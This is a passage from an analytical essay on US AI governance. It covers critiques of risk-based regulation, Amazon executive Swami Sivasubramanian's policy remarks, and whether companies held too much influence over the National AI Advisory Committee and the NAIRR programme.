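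Kaminski's second concern is measurement. Formally, risk is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do, added up over a population. Harms that are easy to count get more attention than harms to dignity or privacy, and averages can hide what happens to small groups. Suppose a hiring system wrongly rejects 2 per cent of 950 applicants without a disability and 20 per cent of 50 applicants with one. The overall error rate is 2.9 per cent, which might look acceptable to an auditor who saw only the total.

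Breaking the figures down by group would expose this problem, but someone would still have to decide what counts as fair. Some lawyers think fairness means treating everyone the same, while others think it means correcting for existing disadvantage. Kaminski warns that risk assessments can make political choices like this one look technical. The danger is greater when private standards bodies or companies make those choices, as they would under Schmidt's proposal.

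The third problem is that risk regulation is meant to prevent harm across a population, and often gives nothing to the individuals it fails to protect. A rejected applicant might want an explanation, a new decision or compensation. Amazon's 2024 post treats civil rights as a reason to regulate a use of AI, but mentions none of these remedies. Rights-based regulation, which four of Sivasubramanian's fellow committee members favoured, would start from what the applicant is owed.

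The best reply draws on Kaminski's own concessions. Lawsuits would work poorly as the main way to control AI, because victims often can't prove what caused the harm, and many harms are small, cumulative or not physical. A rejected job applicant, for example, may never learn that software was involved, so it makes sense to require the employer to test the system before anyone loses out on a job. Kaminski accepts that risk regulation may be "a good-enough fit" for AI in many ways.

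Lawmakers can also combine risk-based regulation with individual rights, as the EU's data protection law already did when Kaminski was writing. The draft AI Act that Kaminski criticised gave no rights to the people affected, but the final version lets them complain to a regulator and, for some high-risk decisions, ask for an explanation. These criticisms are therefore strongest against a law that relies on risk assessment alone.

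They are also relevant to Zapolsky's warning about regulating risks that don't exist yet. Kaminski points out that the United States already regulates some technologies before anyone has proved harm, such as new medicines, which a company can't sell until the Food and Drug Administration has judged them safe enough. Few people would want that system for song recommendations, but it is more reasonable for the rare uses where waiting for evidence would mean waiting for someone to get badly hurt.

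### What Sivasubramanian has said

Sivasubramanian's public remarks since 2022 have mostly been about products, customers and skills. When they joined the committee in 2022, they spoke of responsible development and civil rights, in words largely borrowed from a White House official. Their most direct comment on policy came in the November 2023 interview with the news agency IANS that also mentioned the White House commitments. They said AWS had been talking to policymakers about how to develop AI responsibly, according to Lokmat Times' *AWS GenAI models safe from harmful, bias content* (2023). They did not say what they had told the policymakers or which rules they wanted.

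IANS also quoted Sivasubramanian on the factors AWS considers "throughout design, development, deployment, and operations", such as accuracy, fairness and toxicity. Like other parts of that interview, the passage repeats company wording, here from a post Amazon had published in July. AWS's Chinese site carries nearly the same text under Peter Hallinan's name, in *Amazon Web Services Reaffirms its Commitment to Responsible Generative AI*.

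Sivasubramanian sounded more like themselves when talking about people working with AI. In TechRadar's *This truly is a golden era*, an interview from around the same time, they said companies would set themselves apart by how they "incorporate humans in the loop" for particular uses. Sivasubramanian called this "intelligence augmentation". Like Amazon's policy, it considers the use and not just the model, but it was advice to businesses about building good products and is compatible with almost any kind of regulation.

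On a World Economic Forum podcast, Sivasubramanian argued that AI's biggest benefit would be to make people more productive, perhaps ten times more. They wanted training to reach people who can't code and communities that often miss out. The issue was personal for Sivasubramanian, who had learned to program at a high school in India where the whole class shared one computer and each student got 10 to 15 minutes a week. As examples of how to widen access, they cited AWS's free courses and scholarships, not government programmes.

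By December 2026, Sivasubramanian was AWS's vice president of agentic AI and emerging technologies. In that month's re:Invent keynote, they told customers that AI agents were outpacing the databases those agents depended on: "Your database is the new bottleneck" (Albertson, 2026, *AWS builds out AI strategy with data management, context and on-prem Anthropic*). On the same day, AWS announced that it would run Anthropic's models inside the data centres of governments and regulated industries.

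## Did Amazon and other companies have too much influence on AI policy?

AI companies, including Amazon, had plenty of access to US policymakers between 2022 and 2025. Almost half of the first members of the National AI Advisory Committee worked for companies, and several of those companies, including AWS, later gave computing power to a federal research programme that the committee had supported. It is much harder to show that this access influenced policy in Amazon's favour. Some of the committee's advice went against the interests of large AI companies, and there is no public evidence that Sivasubramanian did anything improper.

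### What would count as too much influence?

Critics often call the problem regulatory capture, meaning that rules or regulators serve the regulated industry more than the public. Showing capture would require evidence that a policy favours the industry at the public's expense and that the industry's efforts brought the policy about. It isn't enough that a company got a policy it wanted, because the policy might also be good for the public, or officials might have chosen it anyway. Drafts that officials weakened after a company objected would be good evidence, as would minutes showing that committee members from companies had blocked a proposal. A membership list is much weaker evidence because it shows only that companies had an opportunity to influence policy.

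Companies could have influenced AI policy in several ways:

- **Seats on advisory bodies**, where their employees help to decide what the government hears.
- **Control of expertise**, if officials and academics depend on companies for knowledge, money or computing power.
- **Lobbying**, in which companies ask lawmakers and officials for what they want.
- **Voluntary promises**, which can make a law seem less urgent. The White House commitments may have had this effect, although nobody knows what Congress would have done without them.

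### Who sat on the committee?

The U.S. Department of Commerce published the names and employers of the first 27 members in April 2022.

| Type of employer | Members | Employers |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 12 | Anthropic, AWS, Credo AI, DataRobot, Google, IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Parity, Salesforce, SAS Institute, Workday |
| Universities | 7 | Brooklyn Law School, Carnegie Mellon, Cornell, Ohio State, Rice, Stanford, UC San Diego |
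| Nonprofits | 6 | AIandYou, Benefits Data Trust, Data & Society, EqualAI, Markle Foundation, Special Competitive Studies Project |
| Trade associations | 1 | BSA, which represents software companies |
| Labour | 1 | The AFL-CIO's Technology Institute |

Companies and their trade association had 13 of the 27 seats, one short of a majority. After Baird of the Markle Foundation resigned that October, they had exactly half. They also held several leading positions. James Manyika of Google was vice chair, which gave him a seat on every working group. The head of BSA led the group on trustworthy AI, and a Microsoft executive co-chaired the research group that Sivasubramanian joined. The committee's chair, Miriam Vogel, came from a nonprofit.

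Members' employers are only a rough guide to their opinions. Liz O'Sullivan counts as a company member because she ran Parity, yet she was one of the committee's strongest advocates of rights-based rules. Credo AI sells software for governing AI, so stricter regulation might bring it customers. The shortage of labour members is more significant, because the committee was supposed to advise on AI's effects on workers but only one of its members worked for a labour organisation.

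### The objection from inside the committee

O'Sullivan and three other members explained their disagreement in a joint statement at the back of the first report. The others were Janet Haven, who runs the research institute Data & Society, the law professor Frank Pasquale, and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO. They also published the statement separately in *Member Perspective* (Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2023) the day before the committee met to discuss the draft report.

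They welcomed many of the recommendations but thought the committee should have built on a rights-based framework, such as the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House had published in October 2022. The report cited the Blueprint, but they called that "insufficient". They thought the United States should put civil and human rights "over corporate concerns", especially because AI companies had amassed so much money, data, computing power and talent.

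Haven and three colleagues wanted Congress to pass legislation, starting with basic data privacy protections. They also called for audits in the public interest, ways for people to get redress, and new protections for workers when employers use algorithms to hire, monitor or fire them. They argued that the public deserved to see where members disagreed and to take part in the debate. They did not accuse Sivasubramanian, Amazon or any other member or company of wrongdoing.

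Their statement shows that the committee considered a rights-based foundation but did not adopt one. In the opening letter of NAIAC's *Year 1 Report* (2023), Vogel and Manyika wrote that AI governance must start with a system's risks and benefits "in a particular use case". This is close to Amazon's position that regulation should focus on uses. But NIST's risk framework takes the same approach, so the committee could easily have reached this view without Amazon's help.

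Other parts of the report would be odd choices for a committee captured by industry. The report supported giving the Justice Department at least $4.45 million more to strengthen civil rights enforcement involving AI. It also asked the government to consider wider use of civil investigative demands, which let officials order a company to hand over documents. NAIAC explained that victims and regulators often can't see what data a company's AI tool uses or how it treats different groups. Large AI companies would not obviously benefit from easier investigations.

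The four also got some of what they asked for. The Commerce Department appointed the members of the committee's overdue law enforcement subcommittee in April 2023. Two months later, the committee made "rights-respecting AI" one of its areas of focus, according to Nextgov's *First AI advisory committee report stresses getting regulatory balance right* (2023).

In October 2022 the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, accused the committee of breaking the federal law that requires advisory committees to make their papers public. CAIDP also objected that the committee had answered none of the more than 20 questions the public submitted at one open meeting, and that NIST had hired a contractor to draft the committee's reports. The committee later posted the public comments from its October meeting. Missing papers make it harder to find out who changed what, but these complaints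 don't show that companies controlled the committee.

### The case for including companies

Congress wanted people from companies on the committee. The U.S. Code provision that created it, *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, requires members to bring perspectives from "companies across diverse sectors" as well as universities, civil society and federal laboratories, but does not set how many should come from each. It also mentions disability rights organisations, but none of the first 27 members worked for one, or for a federal laboratory.

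There is also a practical argument for including companies, which is that people who build AI systems know things outsiders may not, such as what a test costs or whether a proposed safeguard would work. Sivasubramanian was on the committee as an engineer. At a public discussion of the draft report, Sivasubramanian said they had "never been in a policy committee" and joked that the others had been kind to accommodate "a geek" (transcript of Brookings' *The Future of AI*, 2023).

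This is a good reason for the committee to hear from AWS engineers, but not necessarily to give one a vote. Several of the university members were computer scientists. NIST's original *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* also allowed the agency to appoint technical experts who could assist the committee without voting or joining its deliberations.

### How did the conflict-of-interest rules work?

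Sivasubramanian and the committee's other members were special government employees, who are supposed to give the government their own best judgement. He therefore did not formally represent Amazon. Some other federal advisory committees do have "representatives", who are expected to argue for the industry or group they speak for.

The government checked candidates for conflicts of interest before appointing them. Each candidate submitted a financial disclosure statement and certified that they were not a registered lobbyist. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024) required members to file a confidential financial report every year and complete ethics training.

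Members also had to withdraw from some discussions and votes. The rule covered "particular matters" that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or their employer's. U.S. Department of Commerce's *Ethics Briefing for Special Government Employees* (2025), which covers all of the department's advisory committees, explains how far the rule reaches. Its effect on an AWS executive would depend on the subject:

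- **A contract for AWS.** The executive would have to withdraw, because the decision would directly affect their employer.
- **A proposal about all cloud companies.** The rule can cover a whole industry, but there is an exception for advisory committee members whose conflict comes only from their job. The executive could take part if the proposal affected AWS no differently from its competitors. The exception does not cover shares, so an executive with Amazon stock might need another exemption or a waiver.
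- **A broad policy on AI and the economy.** The executive could take part, because the rule does not cover policies that affect a large and diverse group of people.

A waiver lets a committee member take part despite a conflict of interest. Under *Individual Waivers* in the Code of Federal Regulations, an official must review the member's financial disclosure, certify that the government's need for the member outweighs the potential conflict, and issue the waiver in writing.

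These rules are well suited to stopping someone from steering a contract to their employer, but they do much less about the influence that worried the four members. Most advice on AI policy is general enough that the rules let company employees take part, and an employee can follow every rule and still see regulation much as their employer does.

In its first report, the committee described the rules but did not say whether any member withdrew from a discussion or received a waiver. That omission doesn't show that Sivasubramanian broke a rule or ever needed to withdraw. Members' financial reports are confidential, but the public can ask an agency for copies of its waivers.

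### Did AWS benefit from NAIRR?

NAIRR, the federal programme that gives researchers computing power and data, is the best test of both arguments because the committee supported it and AWS sells computing power. Sivasubramanian's research group was responsible for the proposal.

The idea did not come from that group. A separate task force, which Congress had created to plan NAIRR, began work in June 2021, almost a year before the committee first met. Its members included an executive from Google Cloud but nobody from AWS. Academics had been asking for something similar for years because they could no longer afford the computing that leading AI research required. Tech Brew (2025) quotes a Stanford policy brief that concluded no university could build an advanced AI system "on par with industry".

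Critics agreed that academics lacked resources but doubted that NAIRR would make them more independent. *Democratize AI?* (2021), a joint submission by the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, argued that the plan fell far short of democratising AI. The AI Now Institute pointed out that a few technology companies owned most of the necessary computing power and data, and that few others could get them without going through those companies. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the institute, told FedScoop that the plan would be "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech" unless the government fundamentally changed it.

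NAIRR's supporters thought it could reduce this dependence over time. An opinion article in The Hill proposed that the government pay for researchers to use commercial clouds while it built public ones for the long term. This answers the critics only if the government does build the public clouds, since otherwise researchers could remain dependent on commercial ones permanently.

The committee asked the White House and Congress to carry out the task force's plan, but it also warned against "further centralization of power within industry". It argued that a resource with only a few suppliers of data or computing would fail, and it strongly supported using a range of suppliers that would change over time. Haven, whose institute had criticised the original plan, was in the same working group as Sivasubramanian. Nobody has published who wrote the warning, but it is evidence that the big cloud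 companies did not control the committee's advice.

The National Science Foundation launched a pilot of NAIRR in January 2024. AWS promised credits for at least 20 research projects, which researchers could spend on storage, computing and AI services. NSF's list of contributions doesn't include a dollar value for these credits. Microsoft promised $20 million in computing credits, and NVIDIA promised $30 million in overall support. NAIRR has since supported more than 600 projects, so AWS's minimum promise would cover only about 3 per cent of them.

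AWS could still benefit from giving credits away. Researchers who learn to use its services may pay for them later, and AWS agreed to work with the pilot to publicise its resources to researchers. But AWS is donating these credits, not receiving a subsidy, so Whittaker's criticism doesn't describe this part of the pilot well. NSF lists what companies contribute but not what federal agencies or researchers pay them, and there is no public figure for what AWS has earned through NAIRR.

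The critics' concern remains relevant because NSF now plans to make the pilot a permanent programme, with "continued partnerships with leading technology companies". Whether AWS profits will depend on how much computing the government buys and from whom. The committee's recommendation probably affected AWS much as it affected other cloud companies. If so, the exception for a member's job would have applied, but any shares the member held would have had to be considered separately.

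### Lobbying and expertise

Amazon is one of the companies that spend the most on lobbying the federal government. It has to file quarterly reports that identify its lobbyists, the issues they worked on, and the parts of the government they contacted. But companies report their lobbying expenses as a single total, not broken down by issue, so these filings don't show how much Amazon spent on AI. Companies also don't have to disclose what they asked for, so the filings can show that Amazon lobbied on an AI bill, but not whether it wanted the bill strengthened, weakened or stopped.

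NIST did not allow registered federal lobbyists to serve on the committee in an individual capacity. This rule excluded Amazon's lobbyists, but not other employees of companies that lobby.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy. Fifteen described companies influencing which issues policymakers pay attention to, 13 mentioned advocacy, which includes lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned how companies manage information. The experts worried most that regulatory capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. These are informed opinions about the industry as a whole, and they don't show how well any of these methods work or what Amazon did.

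According to Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research*, Whittaker compares AI companies' relationship with universities to the US military's past influence over scientific research. Academics who need a company's computing power may avoid questions that would annoy it, even if nobody tells them to.

Amazon funds some of the places where people discuss AI policy. Cameron Kerry, who moderated the Brookings event where Sivasubramanian spoke, acknowledged that Amazon was a "generous supporter" of the think tank's Governance Studies programme, where Kerry worked. Kerry had also briefed the advisory committee as an outside expert the previous October. Kerry stressed that Brookings was independent, and there is no evidence that Amazon influenced what Kerry told the committee. Even so, Amazon employed one participant in the policy debate and helped fund the institution of another.

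Critics also point to the AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute said afterwards that "Big Tech got exactly what it wanted", as quoted in the institute's *Trump AI plan rips the brakes out of the car*. Brennan was talking about the industry, not Amazon in particular. The administration had its own reasons to favour deregulation, so the plan alone can't show how much companies influenced it. It is also weak evidence about Sivasubramanian, who had left the committee two months earlier.
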